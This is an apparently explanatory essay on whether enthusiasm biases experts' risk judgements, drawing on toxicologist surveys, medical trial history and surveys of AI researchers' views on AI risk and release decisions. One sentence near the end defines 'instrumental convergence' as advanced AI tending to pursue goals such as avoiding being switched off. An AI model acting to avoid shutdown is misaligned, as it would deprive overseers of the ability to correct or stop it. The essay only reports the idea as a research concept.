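Slovic and colleagues report a study in which British toxicologists quickly rated 30 items, such as benzene, aspirin and second-hand smoke, on a scale from bad to good. The toxicologists then judged the risk from a tiny exposure to each, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. At that dose the risks should all have been close to zero, so the risk judgements should have had little to do with the toxicologists' feelings about the items. But 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to judge the risk higher for items they had rated worse, with a median correlation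 of −0.50. Those whose risk judgements followed their feelings most closely also tended to show the strongest inverse relation between judged risk and judged benefit in a separate task.

This is good evidence that experts' judgements of risk are linked to their feelings, at least when they answer quickly, but weaker evidence that enthusiasm leads them to underestimate danger. If the true risk was close to zero for every chemical, the toxicologists' clearest errors were overestimating the risk of chemicals they disliked. They may also have disliked dioxin because they knew how toxic it was at higher doses.

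An earlier survey, reported in *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996), compared toxicologists by employer. The questionnaire went to all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society, and 312 completed it. University toxicologists gave the highest risk ratings for most of the 29 hazards. For some hazards, including prescription drugs and chemical pollution at work, the share rating the risk as moderate or high was more than 15 percentage points larger in universities than in industry.

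Two of the questions come close to testing whether people accept a method only when they welcome its results. The first was whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The second was whether a study showing that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical will cause cancer in humans.

| Employer | Agree that animal reactions predict human reactions | Agree that cancer in animals means cancer in humans |
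|---|---|---|
| Industry | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Government | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| University | 36.9% | 39.3% |

Toxicologists in industry were the most willing to trust animal studies in general but the least willing to trust one that had found cancer. This looks like motivated reasoning, but government toxicologists, who had no products to sell, also became more sceptical when the result was cancer. Respondents also had a scientific reason for doubt, since 85.5% of them agreed that animal studies overestimate cancer risk because some effects occur only at high doses. An earlier American survey found a much wider gap on the cancer question, with 22% agreement in industry, 48.9% in universities and 52.7% in government.

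Any influence employers had is also hard to separate from differences between the people who worked for them. Women gave higher risk ratings than men for nearly every hazard, and they made up 38.1% of the university respondents but only 22.9% of those in industry. The groups also did different work. Slovic and colleagues warn that sorting out the causes would take further research. *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) likewise found that technical judgements in Canada varied with employer, gender and general outlook. A difference between employers could come from money, or from who chooses to work in industry, without any enthusiasm for chemicals. Among the British toxicologists, 91% agreed that rationality suffers when emotions influence scientific judgements.

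Expertise may protect people from assuming that beneficial technologies are low-risk only when the hazard is well understood. *The Inverse Relation Between Risks and Benefits* (Sokolowska and Sleboda, 2015) reports four studies comparing experts with laypeople on well-understood and poorly understood hazards. Technical expertise helped people avoid simply pairing high benefit with low risk when the consequences were well known, but not when the hazard was new and poorly understood, as with stem cell research. A later article in Polish, *Zależność odwrotna* (Sokołowska and Śleboda, 2017), reports a similar contrast between stem cell research and abortion, whose medical effects are well known. Slovic and colleagues describe a similar pattern in finance, from a study by Yoav Ganzach. Analysts judged unfamiliar stocks by their general attitude to them, expecting high returns and low risk from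 stocks they thought were good. For familiar stocks, they correctly expected higher returns to come with higher risk.

A frontier model is closer to stem cell research or an unfamiliar stock than to a chemical with decades of data, so its developers' expertise may do little to protect them from this bias. This is an argument by analogy, and surveys of how AI experts rate AI's risks and benefits are more direct evidence. Sokolowska and Sleboda also found that feelings influenced people's general judgements of a hazard but not their judgements of specific consequences. If that holds for AI, enthusiasm should affect a reviewer's judgement of how dangerous a model is overall more than their judgement of whether it can carry out a particular cyberattack.

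The evidence conflicts on whether careful thinking also protects people. Skagerlund and colleagues found that students who were better at resisting tempting wrong answers to puzzles showed a weaker inverse relation between judged risk and benefit, but they tested only 41 students. Sleboda and Lagerkvist expected the same pattern in people who enjoy thinking, but their survey of 3,228 Swedes, reported in 2021 in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, showed the reverse. Among the people who enjoyed thinking most, those who saw more benefit to humans in a technology saw less harm, with correlations between −0.39 and −0.60, while among those who enjoyed it least, the correlations were positive, between 0.34 and 0.44.

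This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the pattern comes from quick feelings that careful thinkers overrule. People who think a lot about a technology may build a consistent case for or against it, as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would suggest. Alternatively, some of the people who disliked thinking may have answered carelessly. That group's average ratings for both harm and benefit fell between 6.4 and 7.5 on an 11-point scale for every technology, from vaccines to pesticides, as one might expect if people clicked near the same place each time. Even if careless answers explain the positive correlations, the inverse relation remains among people who enjoy thinking, and AI researchers probably belong to that group.

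### Wanting a conclusion to be true

The affect heuristic concerns the first impression that a technology makes. Liking may also influence how long people keep looking at the evidence. In one of the experiments on this that Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992, people judged a student's intelligence from a series of cards containing unflattering information, and could stop as soon as they had reached a firm conclusion. According to Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept turning over cards, looking for something nice to say about him, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

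In another of their experiments, students dipped a strip of paper in their own saliva, supposedly to check for an enzyme deficiency, and the strip did not change colour. Some had learned beforehand that this would mean they were healthy, and others that it would mean they had the deficiency. Students who got the bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test. Both groups saw the same result, so the extra checking came from what it meant to them.

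However, most young people have good reason to think they are healthy, so the students may have checked the bad result more carefully because it surprised them. Edwards and Smith (1996) studied how prior beliefs of this kind lead to unequal scrutiny. The card experiment is closer to testing enthusiasm because it varied how much people liked a student, but people may also have expected better answers from a likeable student.

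Psychologists call the tendency to think an outcome is more probable because you want it a desirability bias, and the evidence for it is mixed. In the classic experiment, people learn what share of a deck of cards is marked and whether they will win or lose money if the next card is marked, and then predict whether it will be. They predict a marked card more often when it would win them money. Researchers have found a much weaker effect when they ask for the probability of an outcome instead of a prediction. In 1995 Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu found so little evidence of the effect in several experiments on probability estimates that they called it elusive. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed the research in 2007 and found good support for the effect on predictions in the card experiments, but not for a general effect on judgements of likelihood.

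AI researchers who hope a risk is small therefore do not necessarily underestimate it. The findings also suggest that a team would do better to ask its members for the probability of a serious harm than to ask whether the system is safe, since the second question invites a prediction. But people have much less room to deceive themselves in experiments with known odds than when judging the uncertain risks of a frontier model.

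### From rating scales to release decisions

The students' answers had no consequences, while a company's decision to release a model can affect millions of people and the careers of those who make it. Kunda's review found that people who are motivated to be accurate put in more effort and attend to information more carefully. Higher stakes may therefore make a team rely less on feelings. But they may also make its members want a particular answer more, because they have much more invested in their system than the students had in a technology like natural gas.

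The size of the effect doesn't carry over either. Nobody has defined how much probability of harm one point on the ten-point scale represents, so a fall of 0.62 points doesn't mean a 6% fall in that probability. A lower rating also may not change a decision. Many of the people who thought nuclear power slightly safer after reading about its benefits would presumably have taken the same position on a new power station anyway.

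AI also differs from the technologies in the experiments because the same capability can be both useful and dangerous. Plentiful electricity does not make a reactor more likely to leak, so reading about it gives a person little reason to change their estimate of the risk. By contrast, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them, so learning how capable it is should raise the estimate. If enthusiasm lowered the estimate instead, the error would be larger than the one in the experiments. But the connection between benefit and risk is also easier to notice in AI, and a researcher who sees a model break into a computer can easily recognise the danger. No one has repeated the high-benefit condition using descriptions of such capabilities and the people who build the models, which would be the obvious way to test whether enthusiasm or the visible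 danger affects their judgement more.

Finally, the experiments studied individuals, but companies make release decisions in groups, which can reduce some errors by averaging their members' estimates. Suppose, again with invented figures, that nine reviewers each make an independent random error of about 30% in either direction. The typical error in their average is about 10%, because random errors shrink with the square root of the number of people. But if all nine also share an enthusiasm for the system that makes its risk look 30% smaller, the average will still be about 30% too low, however many reviewers the company adds. Averaging corrects for enthusiasm only if the reviewers feel differently about the system, and people who have spent a year building it together may all feel the same way.

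## Medical researchers and their own treatments

Experiments with rating scales can show that people who come to like a technology judge it safer, but not how far their ratings are from the truth. In medicine, doctors' early published opinions of a treatment they have tried can often be compared with better evidence from a later randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to the new treatment or an alternative. The gap between the early opinions and the trial's result measures error, though enthusiasm is only one possible cause of it.

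### The portacaval shunt

Cirrhosis scars the liver and raises the pressure in the portal vein, which carries blood from the gut to the liver. Veins in the gullet may then swell and burst, and the patient can bleed to death. In the mid-twentieth century, surgeons tried to prevent this with the portacaval shunt, a long and hazardous operation that joined the portal vein to the body's largest vein so that the blood bypassed the liver.

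*The present status of shunts for portal hypertension in cirrhosis* (Grace, Muench and Chalmers, 1966) reviews the published studies of shunt surgery and sorts them by strength of design and by the investigators' enthusiasm for the results. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Experimental design*, give the counts for 51 studies.

| Design | Marked enthusiasm | Moderate enthusiasm | No enthusiasm |
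|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 24 | 7 | 1 |
| Controls, but not randomised | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Randomised controls | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Verdicts were markedly enthusiastic in three quarters of the uncontrolled studies and two thirds of those with non-random controls, but in none of the four randomised trials. Even with only four trials, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the 34 markedly enthusiastic verdicts had been distributed at random among the 51 studies, the probability that none would be in a randomised trial is about 1 in 100.

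The weaker studies went wrong because surgeons tended to operate on the healthier patients and use the sicker ones as controls. The textbook *Statistics*, by David Freedman, Robert Pisani and Roger Purves, gives the three-year survival rates. About 60% of the patients who had the operation survived, in both the randomised and the non-randomised controlled studies. About 60% of the randomised controls also survived, but only 45% of the non-randomised controls did. In the non-randomised studies, the operation therefore seemed to save 15 patients in every 100, when it may have saved none.

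A later trial, *A controlled study of therapeutic portacaval shunt in alcoholic cirrhosis* (1976), followed 89 patients and found no overall benefit. The shunt did reduce bleeding, as the surgeons had hoped. But patients who had it were more likely to develop lasting encephalopathy, a brain disturbance that occurs when the liver no longer cleans the blood properly. Slightly fewer of them survived, though this difference could have been due to chance.

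Weak designs let enthusiasm survive because they produce little evidence that could contradict a hopeful surgeon. This does not show that enthusiasm led surgeons to choose weak designs, because Grace and his colleagues classified the opinions investigators held after seeing their results. A surgeon with no prior opinion who compared fit surgical patients with frail controls would have seen a large benefit and become enthusiastic for what seemed a good reason. In that case, the surgeon's mistake was ignorance of statistics, which led to the enthusiasm.

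The same thing happened with other treatments. According to the same slides, 16 of 21 studies that compared coronary bypass surgery with patients treated in the past favoured the surgery, but only one of eight randomised trials did. All five such studies of DES, a hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, favoured the drug, but none of the three randomised trials did. Weak designs can also underestimate a treatment's benefit, even when its supporters' enthusiasm is justified, as it was for Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. In the 1954 trials, the randomised comparison found 28 cases per 100,000 among vaccinated children and 71 among controls, a reduction of 61%. A cruder comparison between school grades found 25 and 54, a reduction of 54%, because its control group included children whose parents would have refused the vaccine, who caught polio less often.

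Doctors' reactions to good trials with disappointing results provide better evidence of bias. Mosteller (1981), in *Foreword*, describes the sociologist John McKinlay's observation that when a careful trial contradicts accepted practice, critics seize on its smallest flaws but continue to accept poorly controlled studies of the same treatment. Motivated reasoning would produce this uneven scrutiny. In Neonatology on the Web's *Retrolental Fibroplasia*, the neonatologist William Silverman gives an example from his own work on a disease that blinds premature babies. He and his colleagues treated it with a hormone, ACTH, and at first thought it was working. Their comparative trial failed to confirm this, yet some physicians kept using ACTH because, they said, their results were good. Silverman admits that his team was strongly tempted to explain away the failures, but they ran the trial.

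### What researchers expect of their own trials

Researchers planning a trial have to say in advance how large an effect they expect, because this determines how many patients they need. The trial's results cannot have influenced these expectations, so the problem with the shunt studies does not arise.

Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2010), in *Optimism bias leads to inconclusive results*, compared expected and observed effects in a consecutive series of large cancer trials run by research groups that the US National Cancer Institute sponsors. They defined optimism bias as an unwarranted belief in the efficacy of new therapies. The observed effect matched the researchers' expectations in only 17% of the trials. The median ratio of expected to observed effect, where 1 would be a perfect forecast, was 1.34 in conclusive trials and 1.86 in inconclusive ones. The lowest ratio among the inconclusive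 trials was 1.09, so the researchers had been too optimistic in every one of them. Part of the difference between the medians would arise anyway, because a trial whose treatment works as well as expected is usually conclusive.

The arithmetic of trial size explains why optimism produces inconclusive trials. Researchers often express an effect as the difference between two groups divided by the usual spread between patients. Under common statistical conventions, an 80% chance of detecting the effect requires roughly

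patients per group = 15.7 ÷ (effect size)².

*The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism in sample size* (2025) examined 50 trials in which the median expected effect was 0.60 and the median observed effect was 0.43. A trial needs about 44 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.60, and about 85 per group to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.43. Researchers who optimistically plan for 0.60 when the true effect is 0.43 therefore recruit about half the patients they need, and their trial has only about a 52% chance of detecting the effect.

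Researchers overestimated the treatment effect in four fifths of the 50 trials. Ethics review did little to correct this. The sample-size calculation changed during review in only seven trials, and the expected effect fell in two of those. The reviewers were independent, but they relied on plans written by researchers who were enthusiastic about the treatments.

These figures may exaggerate what researchers believed. Predicting a large effect justifies a smaller trial, which is cheaper and easier to get funded, so researchers have a reason to predict one even if they don't believe in it. *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials* (2024) also found overestimates in four trials out of five, but offers an innocent explanation. A trial is ethical only while doctors are uncertain whether the new treatment is better, but researchers plan almost every trial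 around a success. Mosteller reports that about half of surgical innovations succeed in controlled trials. If researchers plan every trial to detect a benefit of 10, and half the treatments deliver it while the rest deliver nothing, the average result will be 5, even if every researcher knew the odds.

Asking researchers for a forecast avoids this difficulty. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022) reports a survey of such forecasts, in which lead researchers were too hopeful about both the treatments and the practical running of their own trials. That looks more like the general optimism of people with a plan than enthusiasm for a particular drug.

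Researchers can also be wrong about the older treatment. In preliminary results from 45 randomised trials of children's cancer treatments, *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcome in randomised trials* found that the control group did better than the researchers had anticipated in 33 trials and worse in 11. The median difference between the new treatment and the old one was zero. Enthusiasm for the new treatment might lead researchers to underestimate the old one, but general care for these children may instead have improved since the data behind the estimates were collected.

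### Allegiance in psychotherapy

Psychotherapy researchers often compare a therapy they invented, teach or practise with one they have no ties to. Psychologists call a researcher's attachment to a particular therapy "researcher allegiance". It is similar to enthusiasm in the sense used here, although an inventor's reputation and income may also depend on the therapy.

Researchers' allegiance to a therapy is correlated with the results they report for it, but estimates of the correlation vary widely. In 1999 Lester Luborsky and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 across 29 comparisons of therapies, which would mean that allegiance accounted for about 72% of the variation in results. When Thomas Munder and colleagues pooled 30 meta-analyses in 2013, the correlation was about 0.26, or only 7% of the variation. The later estimate is safer to use because it is based on far more data.

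Psychologists disagree about why therapies tend to do better in trials run by researchers who favour them. This allegiance might bias the trials, or researchers might sensibly become attached to therapies that work. In 2012 Munder and colleagues tested the second explanation by looking only at comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy that appear equally effective. If allegiance merely followed true effectiveness, it should not have predicted the results of these comparisons, but it explained about 12% of the variation in them. This is some of the best evidence in medicine that attachment to an idea affects findings, although Munder and colleagues measured allegiance from published reports, which researchers wrote after they knew the results.

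*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (2015) lists several ways allegiance could affect a trial: poor training of therapists, the investigator's enthusiasm for a treatment, failure to publish disappointing results, and the choice of therapists who share the investigator's preference. Only some of these are errors of judgement. If devoted therapists treat patients better, the patients in that trial do benefit more, and the mistake is to expect the same benefit from therapists elsewhere. Researchers may also compare their preferred treatment with a weak version of its rival. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (2025) found that many trials of humanistic therapies were run by researchers who favoured other therapies and included treatments that were not full versions of the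 humanistic therapy. It also cites earlier work on depression in which one humanistic therapy did as well as its competitors once the analysis controlled for allegiance. One remedy is to have supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side of the trial.

### How medicine limits the effect

Medicine's main safeguards do not depend on researchers becoming less enthusiastic. Each removes a decision that an enthusiast might get wrong.

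Randomisation removes the choice of who receives the treatment, and the shunt studies are good evidence that this matters. *Thomas C Chalmers (1917-1995)* (Dickersin and Chalmers, 2014) recounts that Chalmers, one of the reviewers, urged doctors to randomise from the first patient onwards. If they wait, they may become convinced that the treatment works and think it wrong to withhold it from anyone, and then the trial that could prove them wrong never takes place.

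Blinding hides which treatment a patient received from the patient, the doctor or the person who measures the outcome. Cancer trials often cannot hide it from the doctor, so regulators recommend that outside specialists who do not know the treatment read the scans, as *Main factors associated with variability in the assessment of the objective response* (2026) explains. This may reduce bias only modestly. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* compared the specialists' readings with those of local doctors and found that the local doctors slightly overestimated how far drugs delayed tumour growth, but not how many tumours shrank. Only about half of the trials that used both kinds of reader reported both results, so the true difference could be larger.

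Registration makes researchers state publicly, before the trial, which outcome will count as success. Otherwise they can measure ten things and report the one that improved. A public American register opened in 2000. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin later examined large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded. Among those published before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Registration may not explain all of the fall, because ordinary care for heart patients had also improved, which made it harder to show that a new treatment was better.

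An independent data monitoring committee reviews a trial's results while it is running and can recommend stopping it. In the 1980s many cardiologists gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because these were a warning of sudden death and the drugs visibly reduced them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, then gave half of them a placebo. In 1989 its monitoring board had two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, withdrawn from the trial early. By the final count, 63 of 755 patients on them had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

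The drugs had the effect that impressed the cardiologists, but they were also killing people. A committee with no attachment to the drugs could act on the deaths as they accumulated, and people hope outside evaluation of AI models will offer similar protection. We can't infer from one dramatic case how often such committees prevent harm. They can also introduce error, because trials stopped early for good results tend to stop when chance has made the treatment look better than it is.

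### Overrated benefit and underrated harm

Apart from the heart drugs, most of this evidence concerns how well treatments work. Someone can overrate a treatment's benefit while judging its dangers correctly, so the claim about safety judgement needs separate evidence on how researchers judge harm. The affect heuristic predicts that people who overrate a treatment's benefit will also underrate its dangers, but the studies of optimism and allegiance did not test this.

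Several reviews have found that medical researchers neglect harms in their reports. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* describes a review of 11 studies that compared published and unpublished accounts of adverse events. Readers who relied on journal articles alone would have missed between 43% and 100% of the events, with a median of 64%. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, cites a review of 133 trial reports from leading journals. Although 89% mentioned adverse events, 27% gave no information on severe ones and 48% did not say how many patients had withdrawn because of adverse events. Hodkinson, Kirkham and colleagues (2013), in *Reporting of harms data in RCTs*, looked at seven earlier assessments in different areas of medicine and found that harms were inadequately reported across them.

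These figures show that harms get less attention than benefits, but not why. Companies that sell a drug have a financial reason to leave its side effects out of an article, and some of the missing events turned up in internal industry documents and in material disclosed through lawsuits. Many researchers also design their trials around a benefit and plan less carefully for measuring harm. Testing the claim would require comparing how completely enthusiastic and indifferent researchers report harms, and no study described here does that.

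Even an honest and complete report can miss a rare harm. If none of n patients suffers it, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, using the usual 95% confidence limit. If 300 people take a drug in a trial and none develops liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 cases among a million users.

Overrating a treatment's benefit can still cause harm, even when everyone has judged its risk correctly from what they knew. Silverman describes how, over 12 years, doctors blinded about 10,000 premature babies with well-meant but untested treatment, chiefly generous amounts of oxygen, until a randomised trial of oxygen quickly ended the epidemic. A large trial had found by 1953 that DES did not prevent miscarriage, but doctors went on prescribing it until 1971, when researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. Nobody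 in 1953 could have known about the cancer, but a doctor who accepted that the drug did not work would have had no reason to prescribe it.

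## Surveys of what AI researchers think of the risks

Randomised trials eventually showed how wrong the shunt surgeons had been. Nobody can yet check opinions about how dangerous AI will become in a similar way, so surveys can only compare the views of people who work on AI with those of other people. AI researchers usually see more benefit and less risk in AI than the public does, but it is much less clear that enthusiasm is the reason.

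### Experts and the public

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 statements about AI's future, drawn at random from a list of 71 that included "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". They judged how likely each development was within ten years, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

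| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

In both groups, people who saw more benefit tended to see less risk, as the affect heuristic predicts. But the correlation was weaker among the experts (−0.30) than among the public (−0.64). Squaring these figures shows that benefit ratings accounted for about 9% of the variation in risk ratings among the experts and 41% among the public. If liking AI were the main reason experts saw little risk, the correlation should be at least as strong among them as among the public, unless nearly all experts liked AI about equally. A shared feeling could lower all their risk ratings without producing much of a correlation.

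The experts also gave risk less weight than the public did. Brauner and colleagues estimated how far each person's risk and benefit ratings predicted their overall rating. A 10-point rise in perceived risk went with a fall of 2.0 points in the experts' overall rating and 3.6 points in the public's, so risk counted for roughly half as much among the experts. A 10-point rise in perceived benefit went with similar gains in both groups, 6.2 points among the experts and 7.0 among the public. Giving risk less weight in this way looks more like accepting it than underestimating it.

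However, the experts were more favourable to AI overall almost entirely because they rated its risks and benefits differently from the public, not because of these weights. The experts also had a lower starting point, with a predicted overall value of −10.1 when risk and benefit ratings were both neutral, compared with −3.6 for the public. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' formula gives an overall value of about −20, almost exactly the public's own average. Explaining the gap therefore depends mostly on explaining why the two groups' ratings differ.

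Some of the difference may come from who the experts were. About 78% of them were men, compared with 48% of the public sample, and their median age was 36.5, compared with 51. Among the British toxicologists, men tended to give lower risk ratings. Participants also needed only basic knowledge of AI and more than a year's experience to count as experts, and fewer than half (57 of 119) called themselves experts or recognised authorities.

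A much larger survey found that researchers and the public differed mainly in how they saw AI's benefits. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers around the world and compares their answers with polls of the British public from 2023. Only 9% of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers, but 36% of the public, did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives. Yet when asked to choose likely harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. This doesn't contradict the German results, because two people can choose the same harms and disagree about how probable or serious they are.

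O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, who grouped people by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. The largest group of scientists, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of scientists were simply positive about AI. Someone who judged AI from a single overall feeling would seldom see both high risks and high benefits, so many researchers seem able to admire the technology and worry about it at the same time.

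Researchers and the public may now have fairly similar views on the pace of AI development. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews ran in October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* adds that 48.5% of the same researchers expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Ortutay and Sanders's (2026) *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* describes a poll of Americans, published the same month, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast. The comparison is rough because the questions differed and the sample of researchers was small.

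### Researchers' estimates of extinction risk

The best-known figures on researchers' views of AI risk come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. Its 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 participants. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered that wording.

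*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the newest round of AI Impacts' survey. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the answers date from December 2024, although the results came out only in September 2026. Across 1,489 answers, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 10% and the mean was 18%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, citing what appears to be the same survey, reports that a quarter of the researchers put the probability at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more.

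The median doubled from 5% to 10% between the two rounds, but the mean hardly moved. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median that far. Different wordings of the question had also produced medians of 5% and 10% in 2023. The figures are therefore weak evidence that researchers became more worried, but they are no evidence that another year of impressive progress reassured them.

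The survey results also count against the idea that enthusiasm blinds most researchers to the danger. At least half of the respondents put the probability of something like extinction at 10% or higher, and presumably most of them went on working in AI. As with Oppenheimer and Hinton, the main puzzle is why seeing the risk does not stop them.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that surveys that ask AI researchers for a probability treat them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hide how varied and uncertain their opinions are. They also point out that the organisation behind the AI Impacts survey focuses on existential risk. When they asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can believe that extinction has a 5% chance and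 still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that its methods compare well with those of O'Donovan and colleagues. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, compared with 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and they analysed little more than half of those responses. In both surveys, most of the people invited did not take part.

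### Why the gap exists

If enthusiasm makes researchers underestimate risk, those most impressed by AI's prospects should be the least worried. The evidence from the survey by O’Donovan and colleagues is mixed. About half of the researchers thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, was inevitable. They were much more likely than those who disagreed to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but they were also more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry (5% compared with 1%). However, believing that AGI is inevitable is not the same as being enthusiastic about it.

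Researchers in companies work more closely with frontier models than most academics do, and they seem somewhat less worried about the risks. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% versus 4%), which one would not expect from people overly enthusiastic about their own products. Like the toxicologists in industry, they also have money at stake, which could explain any difference.

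The gap may instead reflect researchers' better knowledge of AI. Someone who works with AI every day may know that certain frightening scenarios are technically implausible. In the German comparison, the public was more inclined than the experts to believe that AI will destroy humanity and that humans can no longer control it. But researchers can know how to train a model without knowing how criminals or governments will use it, and nobody yet knows which group is right about the longer-term dangers. Knowledge also does not always reduce worry. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which computer science students perceived less risk from AI than the public did, and another in which people who knew more about ChatGPT perceived more risk.

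The gap could also come from ignorance of the arguments for concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals and graduate students on how well they knew several terms from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of the term or knew only the name. The participants least concerned about catastrophic risk were also the least familiar with such terms.

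This correlation fits the ignorance explanation, but the causation could be reversed, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Much of the correlation may also come from the small group of about ten safety researchers, who knew their own field's vocabulary and took its subject seriously. Most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so either side could be criticized for not knowing enough.

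A result from the larger AI Impacts survey counts against ignorance as the main reason researchers give low estimates of the risk. AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. If researchers gave low estimates because they had not thought about the arguments, this group's median should have been lower.

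Selection can also have a large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average estimate of 50.5% when asked a version of the AI Impacts extinction question before the event began. This was about three times the researchers' mean. The wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed, but the most obvious reason for the gap is that people who attend an event about AI wiping out humanity are often already worried about it. A group that people join because they find AI exciting could be less worried than average.

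Who chooses to respond can also skew a survey's results. AI Impacts tried to limit this by paying respondents and leaving risk out of its invitation. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if they had all given the highest estimates in the survey, removing them would only lower the median to the answer at the original 45th percentile. Activists among the respondents are therefore unlikely to have produced the 5% figure, though the 15% who took part may differ in some other way from the 85% who did not.

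### Following people into a laboratory

A single survey can find that people who work at AI companies see less risk than outsiders, but it cannot show whether optimists choose to work there or whether working there changes people's judgement. The gap should exist before people apply if optimists choose the work, and should develop after they arrive if the work changes their judgement.

Researchers could distinguish between these with a panel survey, which asks the same people the same questions repeatedly. Suppose they ask a large group of doctoral students for the probability of a specific AI disaster, then ask again two years after some of the students have joined AI laboratories. The results might look like these invented figures.

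| Later job | Estimate as a student | Estimate two years later |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | 6% | 5% |
| Elsewhere | 10% | 14% |

A survey taken only at the end would find a gap of 9 points between the laboratory staff and the comparison group. The panel shows that 4 of those points existed before anyone started work, which is selection, and that the other 5 arose afterwards. The comparison group is essential here because most of the later change was in its estimates of risk, which rose by 4 points while the laboratory staff's fell by 1.

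Those 5 points could still have several causes. The new employees may have learned something reassuring from inside the company, come to depend on its shares, or grown fond of the systems they were building. To separate these causes, the panel's organisers would have to ask about excitement and financial stakes as well as risk, and include people who went to work on similar systems without owning shares. They would also have to keep questioning people who left, since otherwise the departure of worried staff would look like a change of mind among those who remained. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes an existing survey that collects experts' forecasts every month, but this panel would also need to recruit people before they choose an employer.

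### A harmful release without any bias

Even if such a panel found that nobody's judgement had changed, the chance that at least one laboratory releases a harmful system might still be higher than any single laboratory's error rate. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several people can each act alone and one person's mistake is enough to cause the harm.

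Suppose that five laboratories could each release a certain kind of system, and that releasing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory assesses it honestly but has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that at least one releases it is therefore

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or 41%.

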